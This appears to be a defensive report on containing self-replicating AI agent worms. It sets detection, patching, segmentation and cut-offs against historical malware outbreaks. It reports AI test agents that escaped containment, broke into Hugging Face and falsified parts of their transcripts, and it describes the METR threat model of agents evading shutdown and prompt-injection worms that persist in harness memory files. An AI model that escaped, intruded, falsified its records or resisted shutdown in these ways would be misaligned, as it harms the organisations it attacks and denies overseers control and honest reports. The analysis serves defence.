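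The work of running a model is harder to disguise. Every call to the model keeps a GPU busy somewhere. An agent that carries its own weights would leave several traces:

- A GPU works for hours while its owner isn't using it.
- A new program loads gigabytes of weights into memory and answers requests from other machines.
- Tens of gigabytes arrive from, or leave for, an unfamiliar address.
- Simple devices, such as cameras, start sending regular requests to a machine with a GPU.

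Any of these would be unusual on an office network, but the first three are normal on servers used for AI, which are the machines such an agent most needs. Traffic from weak devices to a GPU is probably the best of these signs for a worm built like the Toronto one, because few cameras have a legitimate reason to send requests to a language model on a workstation. An agent that uses a remote model produces only steady traffic to an AI service, which many companies now generate all day.

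The Toronto and Palisade tests included no defenders, so they don't show how well detectors can use these signs. Defenders would first need to know how often each sign appears on healthy machines, since that determines the number of false alarms.

#### Where to put the detector

Guan and colleagues point out that a worm with administrator control could hide its use of the machine's computing power. They faced a similar problem in keeping the worm inside their laboratory, because it could alter its own code and any protection on a machine it controlled. They therefore adopted the rule that "containment enforcement must reside in a privilege domain the agent cannot reach".

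To contain the worm, the researchers relied on the hypervisor, the software that runs underneath virtual machines and that programs inside them can't normally change. It blocked all outgoing traffic they hadn't expressly allowed. Another program continuously checked these rules and restored them after any disruption. A further safeguard prevented the worm from starting by accident outside the test environment.

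The same rule applies to detectors. A cloud company can measure GPU use and network traffic from outside its customers' virtual machines, and an office can monitor traffic at its switches. Both can send their records to a separate machine that the suspected agent has no permission to change. For a gaming PC at home, the only outside observer is usually the internet provider, which can see how much data the PC sends but not what its GPU is doing.

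### Agents that reload infected files

Text that spreads between installed agents, like the worm in *AgentWorm*, leaves none of these traces, because it uses the model and harness the owner already runs. It survives a restart by getting the agent to save it in a file that the harness later reloads. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) found 31 such files across three open-source harnesses. On each harness, one message started a chain of three infections with no further human action, and another chain crossed from one harness to the others. The harnesses check for scheduled tasks at regular intervals and load some of these files each time, so how fast the text spreads depends largely on the length of the interval.

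Zha and Wang's defence doesn't try to recognise malicious text. It keeps track of where text came from and interrupts a particular sequence: the agent saves untrusted text, the harness loads it back into the model's context, and the agent then does something risky, such as sending a message. The defence has four rules:

1. Nobody can change the agent's core settings while it is running.
2. The harness marks files that contain untrusted text, and won't load them into the model's context while the agent is able to take risky actions.
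3. Notes enter the agent's long-term memory only if they fit a fixed format, which excludes free-form instructions.
4. After the agent reads something from outside, such as an email or a web page, the harness blocks risky actions or asks for approval until an outside check clears the agent or its context is reset.

The harness applies these rules, so text that deceives the model can't switch them off.

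In tests on one of the three harnesses, the defence blocked every attack chain that Zha and Wang had demonstrated, and the agents could still read files, update their memory and send authorised messages. But the paper doesn't report the number of trials, how often the defence blocked legitimate actions, or how much it slowed the agents. The fourth rule could be a considerable nuisance. An email assistant reads outside text whenever it opens a message, and replying is a risky action, so its owner might have to approve a large share of its replies.

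Ordinary permissions gave only partial protection. When Zha and Wang turned off messaging, the worm could still infect an agent permanently but couldn't spread, and when they turned off file writing instead, it spread but didn't persist. Turning off both stopped the worm but prevented the agent from doing its job.

Zha and Wang also prove that, under their rules, untrusted text can never complete the whole sequence. The proof assumes that the harness controls every file the model reads and every risky action it takes. An agent that can reach files without going through the harness breaks this assumption, and Zha and Wang say such systems would need extra enforcement from the operating system. The defence also can't restrain a weight-carrying or remote-model agent, because the attacker chooses that agent's harness.

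Blocking only the harmful act would leave much of the outbreak in place. Matsuoka points out that an agent without permission to delete anything can still pass the text to an agent with that permission. In a worked example with assumed numbers, two groups of agents infect each other. Neither group could sustain the spread alone, but together they multiply infections by 1.092 per generation. Isolating the agents and preventing the text from persisting lowers that factor to 0.381, so the outbreak dies out.

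### How long intruders go unnoticed

The security firm Mandiant reported in *M-Trends 2025* that the intrusions it investigated in 2024 went undiscovered for a median of 11 days. The median was 10 days when the victim's own staff found the intruder, 26 days when a third party told them, and 5 days when the attackers announced themselves, usually to demand a ransom. These figures leave out intrusions that nobody discovered.

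Attackers can now do a great deal in that time. In one case Anthropic describes, criminals using its Claude models went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

#### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the agents reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part. METR, which evaluates AI systems, attributes their growing number to new test runs OpenAI launched. The incident shows how two technically expert companies detected a large group of AI agents, but not how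 fast copies could spread, because the agents weren't replicating.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security signals, several of which together pointed to a break-in. According to a later Hugging Face timeline, the agents were inside its systems for roughly two and a half days, much less than the usual 11. But Willison reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that they needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator control of several clusters of machines.

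The agents did much of this over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day. To end the intrusion, it closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and revoked the affected passwords and keys. Many of the agents' runs had already stopped on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, so it is hard to say how well these measures would have worked against fully active agents.

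OpenAI took longer, although the agents were running on its own systems. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning its research network. Staff traced the activity to a security test and advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alarm on 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised server offline but resumed the tests on 7 July. It next detected suspicious activity on 19 July, 11 days after the agents reached the internet, and began containing the incident the next day. Willison reports that OpenAI recognised the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

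The June alarm shows that a detector for scanning can still catch AI agents. The response failed because people saw a plausible innocent explanation and let the run continue. Automatic quarantine would have isolated the agents without waiting for that judgement, but it would also have interrupted legitimate security tests, which are supposed to look like attacks.

The agents' own records were not fully reliable either. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. This supports the Toronto team's rule of keeping safeguards out of an agent's reach.

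Hugging Face also used AI to work out what had happened. Its analysis agents went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually have taken people days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. It advises other companies to have such a model ready in advance.

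#### What these delays would mean in an outbreak

The table shows how many copies would exist if an outbreak started from one machine and nobody intervened until the time given. "All" means that the projected number of copies would exceed one million, the upper estimate of the number of machines with suitable GPUs.

| Doubling time | After 12 hours | After 2.5 days | After 11 days |
|---|---|---|---|
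| 2.2 hours | 44 | All | All |
| 11 hours | 2 | 44 | All |
| 1 day | 1 or 2 | 6 | 2,000 |
| 3 days | 1 | 2 | 13 |

A detection time like Hugging Face's would be good enough against all but the fastest of these agents, but the usual detection time of 11 days would be good enough only against the slowest. The Slammer worm, by comparison, infected most of its victims before anyone could have read an alert.

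The first alarm would probably come sooner than 11 days, because every new copy is another chance for someone to notice. This estimate assumes that each copy goes undetected for a random time with a median of 11 days, independently of the others. If the outbreak doubles daily, there is an even chance that someone finds a copy within about three days, when roughly nine are running. If it doubles every 2.2 hours, the chance is even after 14 hours, when more than 80 copies are running. The real delay could be longer, because copies that hide in the same way may all escape the same detectors.

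An early alarm helps other victims only if it includes a description of what to look for. One description of Code Red's attack was enough for everyone because the worm broke into each machine the same way. If an agent breaks into each machine differently, a description of how its copies run their model and contact one another may be more useful than an account of any single break-in.

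## Patching, diversity and segmentation

Detection finds copies only after a machine has been captured, but owners can also act in advance by patching known flaws, running different software on different machines (diversity), or limiting which machines can reach each other (segmentation). Code Red and Slammer both used flaws for which Microsoft had already released patches, so owners could have prevented both outbreaks by installing them sooner. Patching is less reliable against an agent that can look for another way in, but segmentation limits how far the agent can spread regardless of how it gets in.

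### How many machines need protection

Suppose that each infected machine would infect R others if none had protection, and that owners protect a share v of susceptible machines in advance. A worm that picks targets at random then wastes that share of its otherwise successful attempts, so each copy infects only R × (1 − v) others. The outbreak can't grow if this number is 1 or less, which requires:

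v ≥ 1 − 1/R

Owners have to protect half the susceptible machines when R is 2, and 90% when R is 10. A patch that reaches 95% of machines but fails on a tenth of them protects only 85.5%, which isn't enough when R is 10.

Protecting machines slows a worm even when too few are protected to reach the threshold. If R is 10 and owners protect 80% of machines, each copy infects two others. If cleaned machines become immune, the worm then reaches about 80% of the unprotected machines, or 16% of the total. Without any protection, it would reach nearly all machines.

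Since R also depends on how long copies survive, faster detection lowers the share of machines that need protection. The table compares an average survival of ten days with the two and a half days that the intruders at Hugging Face lasted. Its figures are calculated assuming random targets and steady exponential growth.

| Doubling time without removal | R if copies last 10 days | Share to protect | R if copies last 2.5 days | Share to protect |
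|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 hours | 76 | 99% | 19 | 95% |
| 11 hours | 15 | 93% | 3.8 | 74% |
| 1 day | 6.9 | 86% | 1.7 | 42% |
| 3 days | 2.3 | 57% | 0.6 | None |

### Protecting the best-connected machines first

Inside a company, protecting a hub such as a login server does far more to limit spread than protecting an ordinary laptop, because so many possible routes run through the hub.

In *Cyber Network Resilience against Self-Propagating Malware Attacks*, Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues (2022) ran the WannaCry worm in an isolated laboratory to estimate how it spreads, then simulated similar worms on six maps of the connections inside a large retail company. On the map of remote-login connections, which had about 61,000 machines, an unopposed worm reached 97% of them. Securing the 50 best-connected machines, 0.08% of the total, cut this to 1%. On a map of web traffic with 620,000 machines,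 securing the 50 best-connected cut the worm's reach to 11%. Securing randomly chosen machines had little effect on how well the network could carry an infection.

The simulation favoured the defender because its worm could travel only along connections that the company's machines already used. A real worm can try any address the network lets it reach, so the 1% figure applies to a company whose firewalls already block unused connections. The figure also depends on the 50 machines staying secure, which is harder to guarantee against an agent that can try several ways in.

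### How patching fared in four outbreaks

#### WannaCry

WannaCry, which encrypted files and demanded a ransom, spread on 12 May 2017 through a flaw in the file-sharing system of Microsoft Windows. GovAI estimates that it infected about 230,000 systems in the seven hours before a researcher activated its kill switch, and that infections doubled about every 1.2 hours. These figures are consistent only if the worm started from about 4,000 machines. If it had started from one, infections would have had to double every 24 minutes on average, about as fast as Code Red.

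Microsoft had issued a patch two months earlier, in March. The UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that the worm still disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service (NHS). The NHS's technology agency had sent alerts about the patch on 17 March and 28 April, but the health department had no formal way to check whether anyone had acted on them. Most infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so their owners could have installed the patch.

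Some owners couldn't patch their machines. About 5% of NHS computers and equipment still ran Windows XP, for which Microsoft no longer issued routine patches. XP was also built into some MRI scanners, which only the manufacturers could update. Hospitals could have protected these machines by isolating them, and better firewall settings would have protected even organisations that hadn't patched.

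GovAI cites an estimate that 400 million computers ran the affected versions of Windows. Even if owners had patched 90% of them, 40 million would have remained vulnerable, over 170 times the number WannaCry infected. A high patch rate can therefore greatly slow a worm and still leave it more targets than it can infect.

#### NotPetya

NotPetya appeared on 27 June 2017, more than three months after the same patch came out. It destroyed data, mostly in Ukraine, where it first spread through an update to the accounting program M.E.Doc. GovAI infers about 670,000 infections worldwide from two published figures for Ukraine, and estimates the damage at roughly $10 billion. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported that the worm brought down one large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds.

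NotPetya spread inside companies through the same Windows flaw as WannaCry, but it also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to log in to others. Patching didn't stop a login with a valid administrator password, so one unpatched machine could expose all the patched ones around it. The shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc, the Ukrainian accounting software whose updates delivered NotPetya, on a single computer in its Ukrainian operation, and came close to losing all its data. One copy of its central login records survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken that server offline.

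#### Mirai

Mirai spread in 2016 among cameras, home routers and other connected devices, which its operators used to flood websites with traffic. It searched the internet for such devices and tried their factory-default passwords, according to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*. Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* puts its early doubling time at 76 minutes. At that rate, one infection would become about 57,000 in 20 hours, which is close to the count of nearly 65,000 by researchers quoted in eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*.

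The number of infected devices then settled at 200,000 to 300,000. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April et al., 2017) reports a later peak of 600,000. Restarting a device removed Mirai but left the password unchanged, so the device could soon be reinfected. Few owners updated these devices or knew they were infected. After Mirai's source code became public, many other attackers released their own versions.

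#### Welchia

In August 2003, someone tried to fix machines with a worm called Welchia. It entered through the Windows flaw that another worm, Blaster, had begun exploiting a week earlier. *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster* (Bekker, 2003) describes how Welchia deleted Blaster and then tried to download and install Microsoft's patch.

Welchia searched for machines so aggressively that its traffic overloaded networks. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that web services on 50,000 US Navy computers nearly stopped. No reliable worldwide infection count or measured doubling time exists, but the worm spread through a large network within days of its release. On a security mailing list that month, the worm researcher Nicholas Weaver (2003) called the episode the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms.

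The Navy had spent about a month testing the patch and was preparing to install it that week. An officer said of this caution, "Usually, it rewards you; sometimes it penalizes you." Testing protects a company from faulty patches but leaves it exposed longer, and automatic patching involves the same trade-off.

### Why an agent's targets keep changing

Patching shrinks the set of machines that a conventional worm can infect. For a replicating agent, that set can also grow when the agent switches to a better model, finds a password, or reads about a new flaw.

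The Toronto worm succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts (61%) on newly published flaws, which shows that an agent can add targets by reading about them. Guan and colleagues gave it published information about the three flaws, including attack instructions for two of them. The experiment therefore tested whether a small model could follow instructions for an unfamiliar attack, not whether it could work out an attack itself.

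The 61% also overstates how easily the worm could enter new machines. The two flaws with instructions, both in Linux, account for 28 of the 41 successes, but they only give more control to a program already running on the machine. The third, in a programming tool called Marimo, lets an attacker in from outside, and the worm exploited it in 13 of 27 attempts.

Stronger models can develop such attacks themselves. GovAI reports that Anthropic's Mythos wrote demonstration attacks for 18 of 21 Windows flaws disclosed over two months, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release. Attackers can compare a program before and after a patch to find what the developer fixed, so releasing a patch also prompts them to try to use the flaw before machines are updated. An agent couldn't carry a model like Mythos to ordinary machines, but an attacker with a comparable model could write the attack and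 send it to the agent's copies.

An agent can also spend less time on protected machines than on vulnerable ones. The threshold of 1 − 1/R assumes that a worm spends as much effort on each. Suppose an agent spends 54 minutes on a vulnerable machine but recognises a protected one in five minutes. With R = 2, owners would have to halve the agent's growth to contain it, which would take almost 11 protected machines for every vulnerable one, or about 92% of machines instead of 50%. With R = 10, they would have to protect about 99% instead of 90%.

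### How fast owners install patches

Recent figures suggest that patching has slowed. Verizon's 2026 data breach report covers how more than 13,000 organisations patched flaws that attackers are known to have used. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that they fully patched only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 to 43 days.

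*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) draws on over a billion patching records. Abbasi works for Qualys, a security company that supplied data for the Verizon report and sells patching tools. Four weeks after the US government listed a flaw as exploited, 35% of affected instances were still open in 2025, up from 27% in 2024, and 9% remained open in the long run. For a single flaw, this much patching would stop a randomly spreading worm only if its R without patching was below about 3 after four weeks, or below about 11 in the long run.

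Abbasi attributes the decline to a larger workload rather than less effort. The median time from detecting a vulnerable instance to closing it stayed at nine days, but the number of instances grew from 69 million to 527 million in four years.

Owners can patch faster in an emergency. GovAI notes that they patched more than 92% of Microsoft Exchange email servers within 23 days in 2021, when attackers were already using the flaws. During WannaCry, 44% of England's GP practices had the necessary patches by the end of the first weekend. Patching at this speed would be fast enough to affect an outbreak that doubled every few days, but owners need a particular patch to install, and they might not have one if an agent entered each machine differently.

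Against such an agent, owners need machines with no open flaw at all. Suppose that f exploitable flaws a year affect a typical machine, appearing at random, and that each stays open for T years on average. The share of machines with no open flaw is then:

e^(−f × T)

If ten flaws appear a year and owners take an average of 43 days to patch each one, 31% of machines have no open flaws at any given time. Cutting the average to nine days raises that share to 78%, and reaching 90% would require patching each flaw within four days on average. The real share is probably lower than the medians suggest, because the slowest patches raise the average above the median. But open flaws tend to cluster on neglected machines, so more of the others are fully patched than the formula implies.

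### Reinfection of cleaned machines

Guan and colleagues warn that surviving copies of their worm can reinfect machines that defenders have cleaned. This follows from the worm's design, which lets any copy attack any machine that isn't already running one. They didn't measure how often this would happen.

To prevent reinfection, defenders have to close the route the agent used and any other route it could use. If the agent can enter a machine through an unpatched program or with a stolen password, patching the program still leaves it able to use the password. Restoring the machine from an old backup may bring back flaws its owner had already fixed. If defenders clean machines without closing these routes, the outbreak can continue indefinitely.

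Defenders may also assume a machine is clean because it isn't attacking others. Chernikova and colleagues found that infected machines in their WannaCry tests paused for varying periods between attacks. A model with a dormant state described 14 of the worm's 15 configurations better than three standard epidemic models did. An agent waiting for a GPU or a new target could go much longer without attacking, so defenders should look for its files and stolen access as well as its attacks.

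### Software diversity

In September 2003, a month after Blaster and Welchia, Daniel Geer and six other security specialists published *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*. They argued that Microsoft's dominance had created a monoculture, in which one flaw could expose most of the world's computers at once, as a single disease can destroy a field of one crop variety. A mixture of systems would limit the damage.

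If a fixed worm chooses targets at random and can infect only one type of system, its R is proportional to that type's share of all machines. A worm with R = 10 among identical machines would die out if no type made up more than 10% of all machines.

An agent that adapts to each machine gets around much of this protection, as the Toronto worm did on its mixed network.

Diversity can still reduce an agent's success rate, because no model is equally good at everything. Suppose an agent succeeds 72% of the time against one system and 34% against another, the highest and lowest rates for types of attack in the Toronto tests. If a company that used only the first system switched half its machines to the second, the agent's average success rate would fall from 72% to 53%. For a worm that could attack only the first system, the rate would fall from 72% to 36%.

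A more varied network also gives an agent more chances to find a first way in. If each product has a 5% chance of having an exploitable flaw at a given moment, a company with ten independent products has about a 40% chance that at least one is exposed, compared with 5% for a company that relies on one. More products also mean more kinds of patches for staff to install. Some NHS trusts told the National Audit Office that running many versions of Windows was a challenge, particularly after mergers. Guan and colleagues instead recommend putting as little software as possible on each machine.

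Diversity is therefore most useful where a company needs one system to survive the loss of another. Backups that use different software and passwords from the main network would be harder to destroy in the same attack.

### Segmentation and least privilege

Segmentation limits which machines can connect to each other, so it doesn't depend on knowing which flaw an agent will use. If a camera can reach only the server that records its video, an agent on the camera can't attack an office laptop directly, however many flaws the laptop has. Least privilege applies the same idea to permissions, giving each person and program only the access they need for their work.

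A simple calculation shows why small segments help. Suppose that an agent takes over every machine in any segment it enters, and that each segment has m machines. If each infected machine infects q other segments on average, the spread between segments dies out when:

m × q ≤ 1

The boundaries between small segments don't have to be perfect. Defenders can tolerate one escape for every 50 infected machines when each segment has 50 machines, but only one for every 500 when each has 500.

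Past outbreaks show that a worm can infect most of an organization's computers when network boundaries are weak. GovAI cites a Ukrainian bank that lost 90% of its computers to NotPetya, and reports that WannaCry infected 90% of the systems at the telecoms company Telefónica. The insurer Lloyd's assumed a much lower rate in its 2019 worm scenarios, with about 15% of systems infected at the median affected company.

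Chernikova and colleagues come closest to measuring an effect. In one simulation, on a map of web traffic with 287,000 machines, they split the traffic of 50 heavily connected machines between the originals and new machines. They then secured the connections between groups of machines that communicated mostly within their own group. Together, these changes reduced the share of machines infected from about 97% to 11%.

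Such rules can take a lot of work. Another of their methods blocks or monitors a tenth of all connections, or about 680,000 on the busiest map. Many of those connections carry legitimate traffic, so the company would have to decide which ones it could do without.

No comparable experiment exists for a replicating agent. Guan and colleagues call their unsegmented network a worst case and recommend segmentation, but they did not test it. Segmentation could also weaken their worm in a way that wouldn't affect WannaCry, because copies on weak devices need to reach a captured GPU to run their model. A copy on an isolated camera couldn't reach new targets or the model.

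Stolen passwords are a larger problem for segmentation, because an agent can use them to cross a boundary through any connection the victim is allowed to use. Least privilege reduces this risk by limiting what each password opens. For example, separate administrator passwords for each segment would have contained some of the damage from NotPetya and some of the spread in the Toronto run with the leaked passwords.

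Planning matters because cutting connections during an outbreak is disruptive too. WannaCry affected 80 NHS trusts, but only 34 of them were infected and locked out of their devices. Some of the other 46 shut down their email or left the NHS network as a precaution, and others lost access to records they shared with infected trusts. If trusts had decided in advance which connections they could cut, they might have kept more services running.

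### Using AI to find and fix flaws first

Defenders can use the same AI abilities to remove flaws before an attacker finds them. GovAI cites a two-week project in which Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser. Fourteen were high-severity, about a fifth as many as Firefox's developers had fixed in the previous year. If developers find such flaws before releasing a program, users don't have to install a patch for them.

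The benefit arrives more slowly for programs already in use. GovAI argues that AI speeds up finding flaws, writing attacks and writing patches more than it speeds up installing the patches. It therefore expects a new model with these abilities to raise the risk of worms for between two weeks and three months after release. Defenders might start to benefit after six to twelve months, as software that developers have tested with AI replaces older versions.

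The formula for open flaws implies that if AI doubles the number of flaws made public each year, owners have to install each patch in half the time to keep the same share of machines safe. Help Net Security notes that Verizon's figures predate the recent surge in AI-assisted flaw finding, so the patching workload may already be heavier than those figures indicate.

#### A four-month head start

One proposal is to give defenders a powerful model before everyone else. GovAI ran a pilot survey on this idea between July 2025 and January 2026, with 17 to 21 cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong records responding in each wave. Respondents considered a hypothetical model that would help moderately skilled hackers develop powerful attacks on widely used software. Four large software companies and three vetted groups of security testers would get an unrestricted version for four months,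 after which anyone could download it.

The median respondent in each group thought this would make a worm attack costing over $10 billion less likely than immediate open release would. But respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some expected only a small effect. Several doubted that four months was long enough, because defenders would have a huge amount of software to protect and might find more flaws than they could fix. Some also argued that the eventual release would cancel much of the benefit, since attackers could keep using the model to look for new flaws.

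The patching data partly support both sides. If owners take 43 days to install a patch, developers have about 77 days of the head start left to find the flaw, then write and test a fix. That may be enough for the most serious flaws in well-maintained software. The head start wouldn't help with the 9% of instances that stay open in the long run, or with flaws that defenders find only in its final month.

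Anthropic tried a similar approach with Mythos in 2026, initially limiting it to about 150 vetted organisations. This tested the policy in practice, but the survey's respondents answered before the model appeared and couldn't take its abilities into account.

The survey was also about worms that rely on powerful software attacks, whereas a replicating agent can use stolen passwords and careless settings. Giving software companies a head start does little about those, because each organisation has to find and fix its own. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm's technology into an agent that searches a network for weaknesses and helps repair them. Such an agent doesn't need to copy itself, so staff could run it from one machine, limit its traffic, and test its repairs before applying them everywhere, none of which the Navy could do with Welchia.

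## Cutting off what the copies depend on

Patching, cleaning and segmentation all take work on individual machines or networks. If every copy relies on the same outside service, closing that service can stop all of them at once, including copies nobody has found. Remote-model agents are vulnerable to this because they can't do anything without access to a model. A weight-carrying agent on captured hardware depends much less on outside services.

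### WannaCry's kill switch

Before encrypting a machine's files, WannaCry tried to reach a gibberish web address, and stopped if it got an answer. About seven hours into the attack, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins found that the address was unregistered and registered it for a small fee. Infected machines around the world then began getting an answer, without their owners having to do anything.

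This was luck, because the attackers had built the switch themselves. GovAI suggests they may have wanted some control over the spread. Hutchins has said the worm seems to have leaked shortly before they meant to release it.

The switch didn't work on machines that couldn't reach the address. Some firewall operators and internet providers may have blocked the address, unintentionally leaving the worm free to encrypt files. By contrast, blocking a remote-model agent's connection to its model would stop the agent.

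GovAI estimates that WannaCry caused $1 billion to $4 billion in damage. At a doubling time of 1.2 hours, another two hours without the kill switch would have roughly tripled the number of infections. The security company Kryptos Logic claims that the switch prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections, and GovAI infers that the worm could otherwise have infected 50 to 200 times as many systems. For a worst-case version with no kill switch and perhaps no patch, GovAI estimates damage on the order of $100 billion.

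That estimate is a judgement based on rough calculations that gave results from $6 billion to $3 trillion. GovAI discounts the highest results because owners would have had time to disconnect and patch their machines. A company that has already shut down also loses little more when the worm reaches the rest of its computers. The estimate is for an attack in 2017, and security has improved since then.

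### Conficker's control addresses

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched four weeks earlier. It created a botnet, a network of infected machines that one operator can command. To receive commands, every machine generated the same new list of 250 web addresses each day and tried to contact them. The operator could reach the whole botnet by registering one of these addresses, so defenders had to block all 250 every day.

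Researchers worked out how the worm generated its lists, so they knew the addresses in advance. In early 2009, Microsoft, security companies, academics and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed the Conficker Working Group to register or block the addresses before the operator could use them.

The operator responded with a version that would generate 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April, spread over more than 100 national and other registries. The group had less than three weeks to arrange cooperation with over 100 countries. Each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 addresses, so registering one address would let the operator reach about 1% of machines that day. But even if the group blocked 99.9% of the list, the operator could register the remaining 50 addresses and reach about 39%.

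The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, draws on interviews with 15 members of the working group. Nearly all thought the group had achieved its main aim of keeping the operator from using the botnet for a major attack. But two slips in March 2009 let the operator upgrade nearly a million machines to the new version. That version let infected machines pass updates directly to one another, which is probably how the operator installed a program selling fake antivirus software on them in April.

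The members were judging their own work, and the review acknowledges that the operator may have held back for other reasons, such as the publicity. It is unclear whether the group prevented a disaster, but it did make the botnet much harder to control.

#### Why millions of machines stayed infected

Blocking the addresses didn't remove the worm, which could go on infecting new machines without any commands. A year after Conficker appeared, 5 to 13 million computers still had one of its early versions. One member called the clean-up an "absolute failure".

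The worm disabled Windows updates and popular antivirus programs, and it could reinfect a cleaned machine from a USB stick. Many infected computers ran unlicensed copies of Windows, whose owners were less likely to install patches. Some members thought the group should have worked with internet providers on the clean-up from the start, while others thought a full clean-up was never realistic.

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million machines still infected after six years. It compared 62 countries and found that national centres set up to help people clean their computers had no visible effect. Infections seemed to disappear even more slowly than people replaced their old Windows XP machines. The paper suggests that some internet providers saw little reason to act against a botnet its operator could no longer use.

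If the number of infected machines fell from five million to one million in about five years, it halved roughly every two years. To stop a replicating agent by cleaning alone, defenders would have to remove copies within hours or days. A successful cut-off could leave behind thousands of inactive copies and the passwords they had stolen. Those copies could restart if someone gave them access to another model.

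### What a replicating agent depends on

The table lists what an agent might need from others. The times are rough estimates of how long each action would take once the company or owner knew what to look for.

| What the agent needs | Who can withdraw it | Time needed | What this stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hosted model | AI developers and companies that host open models | Minutes to hours | Remote-model agents |
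| A model on someone's exposed server | The server's owner | Days or weeks, because someone has to find the owner | Remote-model agents that use that server |
| Weights from a public site | The site | Minutes to hours | New weight-carrying replicas that download their model |
| Rented servers | Cloud companies | Minutes to hours | Both kinds of agent, but only on rented hardware |
| Money | Banks, card companies and cryptocurrency exchanges | Hours to days | Agents that pay for servers or models |
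| An internet connection | Internet providers | Hours to block an address, weeks to reach owners | Both kinds of agent, one machine or network at a time |

#### Hosted models

A model provider can stop many replicas by closing one account. If 1,000 replicas share 20 stolen accounts, each closure stops 50 of them on average. The provider can also see the text of each request, which encryption hides from a network filter. Replicas that start from the same files may send the same description of their character and aims with each request, so the provider can search for that text until the agent rewrites it.

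A replica that has lost its model can't work out how to find another, so it can continue only if its harness already includes a fallback, such as an account with a second provider or a list of hijacked model servers. Providers would therefore have to share what they know and close accounts at about the same time.

Even an incomplete cut-off gains time. If it stops a share c of replicas and the rest keep growing at the same rate, the outbreak needs this long to return to its previous size:

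delay = doubling time × log2(1 / (1 − c))

If an agent's replicas double in number every day, stopping 90% of them delays their growth by 3.3 days, and stopping 99% delays it by 6.6 days. Defenders could use that time to find out which services the remaining replicas rely on.

Before closing the accounts, a provider could record where the requests come from. The Conficker group got similar information from the addresses it registered, because infected machines kept contacting them. Delaying the closure gives the agent more time to spread, but the list of sources could help owners clean their machines. Some requests would arrive through other machines, so the list would be incomplete.

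#### Sites that distribute weights and software

Taking a model off a public site does little against an agent that already has it. In most of the successful runs by Air and colleagues, the agent copied the weights from the machine it was on, and the replica then needed nothing from outside to keep running. Removing a popular model would also affect its legitimate users, and other sites may have copies.

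A remote-model agent needs a harness, which it may also download from a public site. *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* (Lemmer-Webber, 2026) describes a related case in which an attacker altered the software package Cline so that it also installed OpenClaw. About 4,000 users' machines received it before anyone noticed. The installed agents had no specific instructions and didn't spread. Withdrawing such a package prevents new installations, but Lemmer-Webber thinks many of the agents already installed are probably still running.

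#### Rented servers and money

Cloud companies can act before an outbreak starts by checking who their customers are and how they pay. An agent would then need a convincing identity or a stolen account to rent a server. Free trial servers are a gap if they require little more than an email address. They rarely include a powerful GPU, but an agent whose model runs elsewhere doesn't need one.

The cost of renting hardware would limit large outbreaks of weight-carrying agents. If each replica needs one GPU at $2 an hour, 1,000 replicas cost $48,000 a day. Banks can freeze cards and accounts, though cryptocurrency payments are harder to stop. Neither customer checks nor frozen accounts would help against agents on captured hardware, because the hardware's owner pays the bills.

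#### Connections between copies

An agent that runs on captured machines may still depend on links between them. Copies of the Toronto worm on weak devices need a captured GPU on another machine to run their model, and all its copies share passwords and reserve targets. If defenders blocked these links, many weak devices would lose their model, while copies with their own GPUs could continue separately.

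Connections between infected machines are harder to cut than connections to a central server. The Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes Sality, a botnet active since 2003 whose machines pass commands directly to each other. The security company CrowdStrike disrupted it in 2026 with a "sinkhole", which diverts infected machines' connections to computers that defenders control. Defenders can thus disrupt a network that has no central server, but Sality had already lasted more than 20 years.

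Defenders might also be able to mislead an agent through its own connections. If they could send messages that the Toronto worm's copies accepted as genuine, they could mark every target as reserved. Nobody has tested this, and an attacker could require messages to be cryptographically signed. Conficker's operator used encryption to keep others from taking over the botnet.

### Whether authorities could shut down dispersed copies

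In 2024, METR introduced a threat model called "rogue replication", in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. At the time, nobody had shown an agent breaking into a machine and installing a working copy of its own model there. The Palisade and Toronto experiments have since demonstrated much of the replication, but without authorities trying to shut the copies down. The closest thing to such a test was the Toronto run in which researchers stopped the worm by hand and missed one copy.

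METR also studied agents operating without permission inside an AI company, which is an easier case for defenders. According to Futurism, METR concluded that the agents of February and March 2026 could not have kept running if the company had made a determined effort to stop them. METR added that this risk could increase rapidly.

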